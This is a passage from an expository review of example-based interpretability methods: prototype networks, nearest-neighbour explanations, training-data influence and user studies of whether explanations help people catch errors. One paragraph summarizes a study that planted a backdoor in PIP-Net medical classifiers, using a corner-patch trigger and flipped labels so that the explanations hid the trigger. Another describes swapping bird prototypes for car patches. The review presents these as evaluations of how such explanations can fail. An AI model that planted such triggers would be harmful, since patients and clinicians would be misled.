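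They present this as a case where the method prevented a harmful edit, and judged by accuracy on these data, it did. But the warning depends on the training loss, which a shortcut also lowers. If the test images share the shortcut, removing it will lower test accuracy as well. The fall of 12.5 points therefore shows that the network relied heavily on that prototype, but not whether it should. Testing that would require images in which the suspicious feature is no longer correlated with the diagnosis.

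### A bird classifier with car prototypes

All these repairs assume that a prototype's picture shows what the prototype detects. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested that assumption by giving a bird classifier prototypes taken from photographs of cars.

They began with ProtoViT networks trained on the 200 bird species. For each prototype, they searched a collection of car photographs for the patch whose encoding was most similar, and put that encoding in the prototype's place. They then fine-tuned the network. Accuracy on birds fell by less than three points for two of the three encoders:

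| Encoder | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |

In one correct prediction, the most important evidence was the similarity between a bird's eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes matched black wings to black car doors, or blue feathers to blue paint.

This works because the final layers use only the prototype's list of numbers, not a picture, and any patch with a similar list matches the prototype. The encoder still separates the species, whatever pictures people attach to the prototypes.

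The experiment shows that neither good accuracy nor a high similarity score is evidence of a meaningful prototype. It does not show that ordinary prototypes are meaningless, because Baniecki and Biecek tampered with theirs on purpose, while an ordinary ProtoViT has prototypes of birds. The mismatch is obvious when the replacement patches show cars, but few people would notice it if the patches came from other birds. In that version of the experiment, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points for the best encoder.

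PIP-Net has no projection stage, so this attack does not apply to it. Baniecki and Biecek instead gave it a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the prediction. They fine-tuned PIP-Nets on medical images with a small patch added in one corner and the opposite diagnosis as the label, while training the prototype activations to stay close to those for the unaltered image. On skin lesions, the trigger changed 91% of the most vulnerable network's predictions, while its ordinary accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 87.5%. In one example, the explanation for the new diagnosis differed from the original explanation by a single plausible prototype, and nothing in it pointed to the trigger. Inspecting all the prototypes in advance would not have exposed the backdoor, because the images used to illustrate them contained no triggers.

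### An exact sum of unclear similarities

In all of these networks, as in the worked example, the similarities and weights add up exactly to the score, so listing them is a faithful account of the last step. But the similarities themselves can mislead. An encoder that represented only colour would put a blue wing and a blue car door at distance zero, and the sum would still be exact. When the only features are webbing and water, anyone can see what the representation leaves out. This is harder to see with a deep encoder, which represents an image as a few hundred unlabelled numbers.

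This creates two problems for someone reading a prototype. The similarity score does not show whether the match is in colour, shape or texture. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce an example in which a network gave scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to matches that people may find dissimilar. The highlighted region can also be wrong. ProtoPNet draws it by enlarging the 7 × 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph, but each cell depends on more than its own patch because convolutional layers mix in information from a wider area. One benchmark therefore alters the image outside the highlighted region and measures how much the prototype's score changes. If it changes a lot, the network was using information from outside that region.

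Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, looked for such problems in networks that nobody had tampered with. They trained ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four image collections and compared them on 22 measures of interpretability. Individual explanations often looked sensible, but the highlighted part of a test image often seemed to show something different from the prototype's nearest training patch. Across the test set, a prototype typically covered several body parts.

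Background prototypes were also hard to remove automatically. Chen and colleagues had proposed a pruning step for this purpose. On the bird photographs, it deleted about 108 of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes and lowered accuracy from 70.2% to 69.1%, but the remaining prototypes overlapped the background about as much as before. ProtoPool had the most background overlap, which makes sense because it shares prototypes between classes and many species appear in front of the same leaves or sky.

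Their figures also show why a short sum can still be hard to interpret. ProtoPNet's last layer had on average about 14 non-zero weights per species, few enough to read through. But in a typical photograph, 1,348 of its 2,000 prototypes had a similarity of at least a tenth of the highest one, compared with 68 prototypes for PIP-Net. Most ProtoPNet prototypes therefore respond to some extent to most birds, so a moderate score is weak evidence that the pictured part is present.

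Schlinge and colleagues used smaller prototype vectors and a coarser grid for PIP-Net than the original papers did, and their accuracies were 5% to 10% lower. Better-trained networks might have clearer prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) compiles results less affected by this problem. It uses purity, the share of a prototype's ten best-matching patches that show its most common body part. With the same type of encoder, purity was 0.44 for ProtoPNet, 0.35 for ProtoPool and 0.63 for PIP-Net. A more modern encoder raised PIP-Net's purity to 0.84. Purity may overstate a prototype's consistency, though, because it counts only the ten best matches. Schlinge and colleagues found noticeably lower consistency for PIP-Net when they counted the whole test set.

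### Ten prototypes of the same head

Comparing a class's prototypes with one another reveals a different fault. They are supposed to cover different parts, such as the head, wing and tail, but several often settle on the same region. In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this prototype collapse and trace it to how classifiers train.

Late in training, a classifier's features for images of the same class tend to become more and more alike, a pattern called neural collapse. This helps classification because tight clusters are easy to separate. But if every patch of a sparrow has nearly the same encoding μ, all ten sparrow prototypes are closest to those patches when they are at μ too. Real networks only approach this limit, and researchers first observed neural collapse in the features of whole images, not of separate patches. The argument therefore explains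 why prototypes tend to collapse, but doesn't prove that they must in every prototype network.

Collapse makes an explanation look stronger than it is. Ten copies of the webbed-foot prototype, each with a weight of 1 and a similarity of 2.40, would add 24 to the waterbird score, the same as a single copy with a weight of 10. The explanation shows ten pictures but contains only one piece of evidence. A person who removes one faulty prototype may also leave nine others like it in place.

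Earlier methods added a penalty for similar prototypes, which the pressure to classify well can overpower. Jia and colleagues instead require the prototypes of a class to be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and they measure similarity by the squared inner product with a patch's encoding f. For perpendicular unit vectors u_1 and u_2,

(u_1 · f)² + (u_2 · f)² ≤ ‖f‖²

so two prototypes cannot both match the same encoding perfectly. Their method, Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), also learns how many prototypes each class needs and penalizes prototypes that respond to overlapping regions.

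They measured consistency, which is higher when a prototype lands on the same body part in different images. The results on the bird photographs, all with the same type of encoder, were:

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 84.0% | 56.0 |
| AMP without the perpendicular requirement | 85.2% | 65.0 |
| AMP | 88.4% | 76.8 |

The best ordinary network in the comparison reached 89.2%, so little of the accuracy gap remains. More than half of the gain in consistency came from requiring the vectors to be perpendicular. On car photographs, consistency rose from 26.5 to 50.2, but many prototypes still match different parts in different photographs. Perpendicular vectors differ in the encoder's representation, but a person may not see different things in the patches that match them.

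### Making prototypes easier to read

Several other repairs try to bring the network's similarities closer to human ones. Showing many patches for each prototype instead of one gives viewers a better idea of what the patches have in common, though viewers still have to guess. A variant called LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture, so its explanations can at least show whether colour mattered.

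A direct check is to change one property of the image, such as its colour, and see whether the prototype still responds. Elhadri and colleagues point out that this tests the network itself. Asking a vision-language model to describe the prototype is easier, but the description only shows what that second model recognizes in the picture.

Michalski and colleagues try to fix prototypes that mix two concepts, such as a head and a wing. Their method, YoursProtoP, copies the mixed prototype in a trained PIP-Net. A person or an automatic procedure sorts some of the prototype's best-matching patches into two groups, and the method then trains the original on one group and the copy on the other, with the encoder frozen. Splitting ten prototypes on the bird photographs raised purity from 0.84 to 0.90 and left accuracy at 84.3%. In a study, 54 participants rated 80% to 88% of the split prototypes as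 more consistent than before. On a set of computer-generated birds, though, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

A purer prototype is easier to judge but not necessarily a better reason for a prediction. A prototype of the coloured patches in the skin-lesion photographs could be perfectly pure, since all its matches would show coloured patches. Purity makes such a shortcut easier to find, but someone still has to remove it.

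Baniecki and Biecek suggest using concept bottleneck models where security matters. These models first predict named concepts, such as "webbed feet", and then predict the class from those concepts. People supply the names and training labels for the concepts, so users don't have to guess what a concept means from a few patches, and an attacker can't swap in pictures of cars. However, the labels are expensive to collect, and Baniecki and Biecek had found no research on whether a hidden backdoor could fool these models too.

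## Nearest neighbours inside a trained deep network

Designers have to build prototypes into a network before they train it, but a nearest-neighbour search works with any trained network. A program records the activations in one hidden layer for each training example, then finds the examples whose activations are closest to those of an input the network got wrong. These neighbours show which examples the network represents as similar to that input. The network does not use them when it makes a prediction, so showing that they caused the error takes further evidence.

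### Credibility from every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, look for neighbours at every layer of a network. If a network labels a photograph of a panda "school bus", the image starts out among the pandas, and at some layer its representation must move towards the buses. Disagreement among the neighbours' labels is therefore a sign that the training data do not support the prediction. The method has three steps:

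1. At each layer, find the k training examples closest to the input. Papernot and McDaniel use k = 75.
2. For each possible label, count the neighbours at all layers that have a different label.
3. Compare this count with the counts for a calibration set, which consists of labelled inputs kept out of training. The label's score is the share of calibration inputs whose count, for their own correct label, is at least as high.

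Deep k-NN predicts the label with the highest score, and this score is the prediction's credibility. The prediction's confidence is 1 minus the second-highest score.

Suppose a network has three layers and k is 5, so that a photograph of a bird has 15 neighbours. Nine are waterbirds and six are landbirds, so the count against "waterbird" is 6 and the count against "landbird" is 9. Among 20 calibration photographs, one has a count of 9, one has a count of 6, and the rest have lower counts. Each label's score is the share of calibration photographs with a count at least as high as the count against that label. "Waterbird" therefore scores 2/20, or 10%, and "landbird" scores 1/20, or 5%. The prediction is "waterbird", with a credibility of 10%, which is its own score, and a confidence of 95%, which is 100% minus the score for "landbird". Confidence is high because "landbird" is even less plausible,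 but the training data give little support to either label.

Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. Accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original networks. They also gave two of the networks inputs unlike their training data:

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Average credibility | Network's own average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
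| Handwritten digits | Letters | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | Animals and vehicles | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

The paper summarizes these results as credibility below 10%, compared with 20% to 50% for the plain network, but only the network for handwritten digits stayed below 10%. The two columns also use different scales. Credibility is a rank among calibration inputs, so up to about a tenth of ordinary inputs will also fall below 10%. Flagging every input below that level would catch many of the letters, but also some normal digits.

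Papernot and McDaniel hoped that low credibility would also expose images deliberately altered to fool a network. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) found that the method protects against such images much less than the first tests had suggested.

The neighbours can also suggest what led to an error. A widely used image network had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football "basketball", and earlier researchers had linked this to skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten nearest training images of basketball in the last hidden layer. Seven of the images showed black players and three showed white players, often with a ball of a similar colour in the air. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped the ball out of the photograph, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class all showed white tennis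 players on grass.

The cropping is better evidence than either list because it shows that changing that part of the image changed the prediction. Papernot and McDaniel acknowledge that it does not rule out skin colour as a second influence. Their lists contained only images from the predicted class, which means the lists could not show whether images of other sports were just as close.

### The neighbours of misread sentences

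*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) applied Deep k-NN to text. One of its tasks used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which the model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The people who wrote the sentences had habits that reveal the answer, such as using "nobody" in contradictions.

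Wallace and colleagues measure a word's importance by deleting it and recording how much the share of neighbours with the predicted label falls. "Nobody" was the most important word in every contradiction where it appeared. However, these scores describe the k-NN version of the model. The original model may use the words differently, even though its accuracy was about the same (81.2%, against 81.0% for k-NN).

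Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, read the neighbouring sentences themselves. They used last-layer representations from BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that are small by current standards. They rescaled each number in the representation to have the same average and spread across the training data, because numbers with a wide range could otherwise dominate the distances, as water does for the seven birds.

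A BERT model trained on 1,666 SNLI sentence pairs misclassified a pair whose first sentence describes a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air. The second sentence says that a man's feet are not touching the ground, which follows from the first, but BERT labelled the pair a contradiction. The four nearest training pairs were all contradictions, and all mentioned colours, such as purple shorts or black boots. This suggested that BERT had learned a spurious link between colour words and contradiction.

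Rajani and colleagues used the neighbours to form a hypothesis about the training data, then used LIME to test whether the colour words affected the network's predictions. LIME alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. It also found that the colour words had a strong effect.

They then trained BERT on a larger version of the data, with 8,330 pairs, which included copies of the original pairs that people had edited as little as possible to change the correct label. These edits should weaken spurious links, because the label changes while most of the wording stays the same. BERT now classified the jumping man example correctly. However, the example's four new nearest neighbours all had the label "entailment" and a negation in the second sentence, such as "not sitting". The correct answer may therefore have depended on another superficial pattern.

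Augmentation also caused new errors. In one pair, the second sentence says one man is dressed up for a night out and the other is not. BERT correctly predicted "neutral" before augmentation but "contradiction" afterwards. All four nearest pairs now contained "not", and three of them were contradictions. The fourth was labelled "entailment", apparently by mistake, since its first sentence describes people using microscopes and its second says they are not.

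Rajani and colleagues found that "not" occurred in about 37% of the original training examples and 60% of the augmented ones. The word became more common, but not necessarily a better predictor of contradiction. BERT's accuracy on entailment pairs that contained a negation was 10% lower after training on the augmented data, which is more direct evidence.

### Finding planted label errors

Nearest neighbours can also help find mislabelled training data. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the 1,666 training pairs. They then ran BERT on separate pairs and marked the nearest training pair as suspicious if its label disagreed with BERT's prediction.

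This method had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.73, meaning that 84% of the pairs it marked were wrong and it found 73% of the planted errors. With about 167 planted errors, it would find about 122 and wrongly mark about 23 correct pairs. Finding as many errors by the usual method, inspecting the examples that the network fits worst, would have required checking about 65% of the training data.

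Real labelling mistakes may be harder to find than planted ones. People tend to mislabel ambiguous sentences, and the network's predictions are less reliable on those sentences too. When Rajani and colleagues applied the method to the augmented data, it found several real mistakes, but some of the pairs it marked had correct labels.

Using the neighbours' vote whenever the network had low confidence raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 44.4% to 47.9% on a set of deliberately difficult sentence pairs, but every other gain in overall accuracy was 1.3 points or less. Distances in the network's own representation added little, as with the trust score.

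### Running the neighbours through the network

Another way to use the neighbours is to see how the network classifies them. Bilgin and Gunestas, in *Explaining Inaccurate Predictions of Models through k-Nearest Neighbors* (2021), find the training examples closest to a misclassified input and run each one through the same network. They distinguish five cases:

| Neighbour's label, compared with the input's correct label | Network's answer for the neighbour | Suggested reading |
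|---|---|---|
| Same | Right | The network fits well here, so the error is unexpected |
| Same | Wrong | The network may fit the data poorly |
| Different | Right | The neighbour may have misled the network; if most neighbours are like this, the input is an outlier or near a class boundary |
| Different | Wrong, but not the same answer as for the input | No clue |
| Different | Wrong, with the same answer as for the input | The input may be an outlier in its class |

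The first test used measurements of iris flowers. A network had mistaken a versicolor iris for virginica. Of that flower's 11 nearest neighbours, eight were virginica flowers that the network classified correctly, two were correctly classified versicolor flowers, and one was a virginica flower that the network misclassified. A plot of petal sizes confirmed that the flower mistaken for virginica was near the boundary between the two species.

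For photographs, Bilgin and Gunestas measured distance in a hidden layer, because comparing pixels gave poor matches. When they compared pixels, the three images closest to a photograph of a cat were a deer and two birds. In the hidden layer, the closest three were two cats and a deer. Their network for CIFAR-10 misclassified 3,139 of 10,000 test images. Almost half of the misclassified images' three nearest neighbours belonged to a different class and were correctly classified. They conclude that the misclassified images were probably outliers or near class boundaries.

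That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. A network computes its answer from its hidden layers, so an image it mistakes for a deer will usually be close to images of deer in those layers. Finding correctly classified deer nearby mostly restates the error and does not explain why the network represents a frog, for example, as similar to a deer.

The five cases can suggest underfitting when the network misclassifies neighbours that belong to the correct class. They cannot identify overfitting, in which a network fits its training data much better than new data. An overfitted network may classify every training example correctly, which leaves only the two cases in which the network classifies the neighbour correctly, and those also occur in well-fitted networks. Detecting overfitting requires comparing accuracy on training and test data. The five cases also cannot distinguish between Meek's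 four types of error.

### Does a near neighbour cause the prediction?

If a neighbour caused a prediction, removing it from the training data and retraining the network should affect that prediction. Rajani and colleagues tested this for whole data sets. They counted how often each of the 1,666 training pairs appeared among the 16 nearest neighbours of other training pairs, removed the 10% that appeared most often, and retrained BERT. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points, compared with 1.2 points when they removed the same number at random. Increasing the share to 30% lowered accuracy by about 6 more points, compared with 4 for random removal.

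The result shows that frequently retrieved examples matter more than average to the network's overall accuracy. The experiment did not test whether individual predictions depend on their neighbours, though Rajani and colleagues also take the result as evidence that they do. The removed pairs may simply have been typical examples that help with many inputs, including ones not close to them.

In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) tested individual predictions. For each of 500 test images, they removed the 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 nearest training images, measured in the network's last layer, and retrained the network from scratch.

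| Neighbours removed | Changed predictions, MNIST | Changed predictions, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 21.2% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 23.2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 22.8% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 23.4% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 19.5% |

Removing one image out of 50,000 is unlikely, by itself, to have changed a fifth of the predictions on CIFAR-10. Removing 20 images had no more effect than removing one, which suggests that most of the changes came from retraining. Two networks trained on the same data often disagree about difficult images because training involves chance. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no comparison with random removals or with retraining on the full data, so their results do not separate the effect of removing images from the effect of retraining.

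The loss, which measures how badly the network predicts the correct label, supports the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, it fell for about 70% of the test images after the neighbours were removed, although removing helpful neighbours should raise it. Removing the examples chosen by influence functions, which use gradients to estimate the effect of each training example, changed a similar share of predictions.

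Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining training images contained enough information to replace the removed ones. Likewise, if W1 were removed, a second copy of it would replace it for the seven birds. A small effect from removing an example therefore does not show that the network learned nothing from it, because the network may have learned the same thing from many others.

### Similarity is only part of influence

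A little algebra shows why distance is not enough. Suppose the network's last step is f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the last hidden layer and w is a list of weights. One training step on example i, using half the squared error as the loss, changes the output for a new input x by

η × (y_i − f(x_i)) × (φ(x_i) · φ(x))

where η is the size of the step. The last factor is the similarity between the two inputs. The middle factor is the network's remaining error on example i. If two examples are equally similar to x but have errors of 0.5 and 0.01, the first has 50 times as much effect. A list of neighbours would treat them as equally important.

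*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) shows that similarity alone equals an example's influence in one artificial case, a single training step with a specially constructed loss. In the formula above, a loss of −f(x_i) does this by removing the middle factor. Deleting an example and retraining is a different intervention, in which the other examples can make up for the missing one and φ can change.

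*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* treats similarity to a training example and the effect of removing that example as measures of different things. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explicitly assumes that training on similar examples is more likely to help than training on unrelated ones. AirRep, a method from *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), trains a representation specifically so that similarity matches estimated influence, whereas an ordinary hidden layer is not trained to do this.

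### Neighbours and edited training data in a language model

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) compared hidden-layer neighbours with the results of changing the training data. They studied Olmo-3-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters and public training data. The model's accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78% when its response began with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay".

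To see where this might come from, they compared the hidden states of the responses with those of training documents. For each response state, they found the ten nearest document states and noted the documents' sources. Starting a response with "Okay" increased the share of neighbours from synthetic reasoning traces, which are machine-written examples of working through a problem. "Okay" is also the first word of 83% of them. The neighbours suggest that the model learned the association from these traces.

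Wang and colleagues then replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for a late training stage and repeated that stage. Starting a response with "Chicken" gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% after the same training on unedited data. Starting with "Okay" gave 38.3% in the model trained on the edited data. The accuracies for "Chicken" and "Okay" are lower than the original 78% because these runs used a tenth as much late-stage data. The experiment confirmed that this stage of training can turn an arbitrary word into a cue for reasoning.

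But "Okay" kept its effect even though the word no longer appeared in the late-stage training data, perhaps because it had already improved accuracy before that stage began. The neighbours provided little evidence of this earlier cause, since none of the larger shifts in similarity were towards documents from the first stage of training. They had helped identify data that could produce the effect, but the effect did not depend on those data alone.

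Similarity was also a poor guide to whether the reasoning would succeed. Starting with "Problem" moved the hidden states towards another group of texts about reasoning, yet only 6.3% of the answers were correct. In one response, the model restated the task and listed steps but never calculated the answer. The neighbours seem to have reflected the style of the response more than its quality.

### Replacing the output layer with k-NN

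If k-NN makes the final prediction, we know that the neighbours were used to make it. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, EBE-DNN. It trains an ordinary image network, ResNet18, keeps the weights fixed, and replaces the output layer with a vote among the nearest training images. With k = 10, each neighbour contributes a tenth of the vote.

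On three datasets of small images, this method was about as accurate as the original network if the representation came from a suitable layer. On CIFAR-10, layers 16 and 19 worked well but layer 15 did much worse. The number of neighbours mattered less than the choice of layer.

The choice of layer also changes the explanation. For a photograph of a blue car, neighbours from the first layers mostly shared its colours, while those from the middle layers had similar bonnets and headlights. Some neighbours from the deepest layers looked quite different but were still cars. The same answer could therefore have several explanations, one from each layer, and each would be exact for the k-NN model that uses its layer.

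Dong and colleagues suggest that the nearest neighbours offer some insight into how ResNet18 classifies images. But they are an inexact, post-hoc explanation of the original network, because its output layer uses weights instead of a vote. In Yadav and Chaudhuri's tests, the single nearest neighbour in the last layer had the same label as the network's prediction for 99.8% of MNIST images but only 88.1% of CIFAR-10 images. For the other images, the neighbour would support an answer that the network did not give.

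### Larger image memories

Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, tested the same idea on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They used DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, and gave closer neighbours more weight in the vote. The table compares this with the usual method, a linear output layer on the same encoder:

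| Test images | Linear output layer | k-NN |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.3% | 83.6% |
| ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set | 78.0% | 75.6% |
| ImageNet-A, unusually difficult photographs | 71.3% | 58.8% |
| ImageNet-R, art and other renditions | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 59.3% | 61.5% |

Using k-NN to get an exact explanation lowers accuracy by less than three points on ordinary photographs but by about 12 on two of the shifted sets. Adding many more photographs to the memory, labelled by another network, raised k-NN's accuracy to 73.7% on ImageNet-R but only to 61.1% on ImageNet-A. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) also finds that k-NN on recent encoders matches one strong supervised network but trails the best ones.

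People can repair errors without retraining the network. Geirhos and colleagues counted how often each stored image contributed to a wrong decision on the training data, then reduced the weight of the images that did so most often. This raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1%. In one example, the five nearest images all looked reasonable but had four different labels. The first two had often contributed to errors, and reducing their weight corrected the prediction. Some other apparent errors seemed to come from doubtful labels in the test set.

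Accuracy rose further, to 88.5%, when Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older vision-language model, was given the 50 nearest images with their labels and chose the answer. But Gemini can weigh the examples in any way, so the list of neighbours no longer exactly accounts for the decision.

### Keeping real images out of the encoder

Even when k-NN makes the decision, its explanation is exact only for the vote among neighbours. The encoder also learned from data, and deleting an image from the memory does not undo its effect on the encoder. Di Salvo and colleagues report that DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images. Those images appear in the explanation only if they are also in the memory.

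In *Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Baradad and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by training the encoder only on abstract patterns generated by simple programs. Real images are stored only in the memory, so deleting one removes its influence completely. They can therefore calculate the exact effect of each deletion without retraining.

Fewer than 0.6% of the ImageNet training images changed any test prediction when individually deleted from the memory. This supports the idea that most neighbours are replaceable. The network was not retrained after each deletion, so random variation between training runs cannot affect the result.

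On ImageNet, k-NN was less accurate with the best such encoder (37.9%) than with an encoder trained on photographs of places (47.3%) or one trained on ImageNet itself (68.9%). On photographs of flowers, however, it was more accurate with the best such encoder (75.2%) than with the one trained on places (59.5%).

The encoder was never trained on real objects, so it may not represent the hand and face of a dial as parts of one thing. Many of the errors occur because it then retrieves an image with similar-looking regions but the wrong class. Deleting that image could change the prediction, but the encoder would still represent other dials in the same way.

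## Whether showing examples helps people catch wrong predictions

Neighbours and prototypes help with a diagnosis only if the person looking at them notices the fault. Researchers have tested this on more than 2,000 people, but with different tasks. Some asked people to spot wrong answers, others asked them to predict the model's answer, and a few came close to asking what had gone wrong inside the model.

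Spotting a wrong prediction, predicting the model's output and finding the cause of an error are different tasks, and a person can succeed at one without succeeding at the others. For example, when k-NN with k = 3 classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, someone who knows birds can see from the photograph that the answer is wrong. Predicting that answer only requires counting the neighbours' labels, which a person can do without knowing anything about birds. Neither task requires noticing that the training data contain too few waterbirds on land, which a person would have to know to fix the model.

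### Neighbours compared with heatmaps

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared neighbours with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the network. Each of 320 people judged whether the network's labels for 30 photographs were right. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and some groups also saw a heatmap or the three closest training images from the predicted class. A third of the labels were right, a third were wrong labels for ordinary photographs, and a third were wrong labels for photographs subtly altered to fool the network.

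| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap made without the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The heatmap made without the network came from a separate program that marks the most eye-catching object. It was about as useful as GradCAM, so people may have learned little from GradCAM beyond where the object was.

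Nearest neighbours did best on ImageNet. In one example, the network had labelled a photograph of a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. On dog breeds, people were significantly less accurate with neighbours than with no explanation. The nearest images of the wrong breed often looked almost identical to the right breed, especially to people who did not know dogs.

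The altered photographs seem to account for much of this harm. When Nguyen and colleagues left them out and weighted the others by how often each kind occurs, the neighbour group scored highest on dogs too, at 82.9%. But a rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence level scored 81.1% without human involvement.

The researchers also tested 11 machine-learning experts on ImageNet. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw GradCAM averaged 68.0%. That agrees with the larger experiment, but the groups are too small to show much by themselves.

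Before each question, every group also saw three training images of the predicted class. The experiment therefore measures how much the nearest examples help people who have already seen a few ordinary ones. They would probably help more if people had seen no other examples.

### When neighbours make people too trusting

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested 709 people on ImageNet and on photographs of 200 bird species. Half of the predicted labels were wrong. One group saw an ordinary network's decisions without an explanation. Another saw a k-NN classifier's decisions with up to five of the neighbours that had voted for the label. Other groups saw decisions from classifiers that compare small regions of the images, with boxes around the five pairs of regions used in each comparison.

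On bird photographs, the boxes helped people judge whether the classifier was right. With the better of the two region-matching classifiers, people who saw the boxes judged correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 65.7% for people who saw the same kind of explanation with the boxes hidden. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and the group without explanations was the most accurate (81.6%, against 75.8% for the group shown k-NN neighbours). The groups judged different classifiers' decisions on different photographs, though, so the explanations may not account for the whole gap.

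Neighbours from the predicted class look similar to the input whether or not the prediction is right. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) therefore also tried showing images from other classes. They showed 33 people five images of the predicted bird species, and showed 27 people one image from each of the five species the network rated most likely.

Two other studies addressed the same kind of question about prototypes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 experiments with 50 participants each, covering methods that include ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree compares an image with one prototype at a time as the image moves through a decision tree. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) added prototypes to already trained networks without changing their predictions, and tested the prototypes with 60 people per data set.

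The table gives the results for bird photographs. A person who accepted every prediction, or guessed at random, would average 50% in the last column.

| Shown to participants | Wrong predictions rejected | Right predictions accepted | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (2022 study) | 41% | 90% | 66% |
| k-NN neighbours (2022 study) | 33% | about 96% | 65% |
| Neighbours with matched regions (2022 study) | 53% | 86% | 70% |
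| Five images of the predicted species (PCNN) | 22% | 91% | 57% |
| One image from each of five species (PCNN) | 49% | 80% | 65% |
| ProtoPNet prototypes (HIVE) | 46% | 73% | 60% |
| ProtoTree prototypes (HIVE) | 37% | 66% | 52% |
| EPIC prototypes | 29% | 61% | 45% |

Comparisons between studies are unreliable because the participants, photographs and questions differed. Within the 2022 study, people shown k-NN examples caught fewer errors than people given no explanation, but they also accepted more correct labels, so the average barely changed. The examples mainly seem to have made people more willing to accept a label, whether or not it was correct.

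Showing several species made people more suspicious of the labels and better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Whether that is useful depends on how common errors are. The classifier in the PCNN study was right about 88.6% of the time, but half of the labels in the experiment were wrong. If people behaved the same way at the classifier's normal error rate, those shown five species would catch about 31 more errors per 1,000 birds than those shown only the predicted species, but would also reject about 99 more correct labels. Their overall accuracy would be 76%, compared with 83% for people shown only the predicted species and 88.6% for accepting every label. Showing several species would still make sense if missing an error were more than three times as bad as rejecting a correct label.

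The prototype results are worse. Participants in the HIVE study believed 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions and 62.8% of ProtoTree's. With EPIC's prototypes, people accepted wrong predictions about birds more often than correct ones (71% versus 61%). They did somewhat better on ImageNet, where they rejected 44.7% of wrong predictions and accepted 63.7% of correct ones.

Neither prototype study had a group without explanations, so the studies cannot show whether prototypes made people more trusting. *HIVE* also presented the prototypes in a simplified form. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants saw the prototypes sorted by class and without their activation values, unlike in the models' own calculations. In errors like the one where grass outweighs webbed feet, people can see from the pictures that both features matched, but they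 need the activation values to tell which one decided the answer.

Kim and colleagues had reasons to simplify, since ProtoPNet's full explanation of one prediction includes ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps, scores and weights. They also found that people's ratings of how similar the matched regions looked had almost no correlation with ProtoTree's scores (0.06) and no significant agreement with ProtoPNet's, a problem that adding the scores would not solve.

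In a harder test, participants saw four predictions for the same bird, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. When the model's answer was correct, they picked it 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. The study has no results from this test for prototype models on images they misclassified, where users would most need help. With GradCAM, participants' accuracy fell from 71.2% when the model was right to 26.4% when it was wrong.

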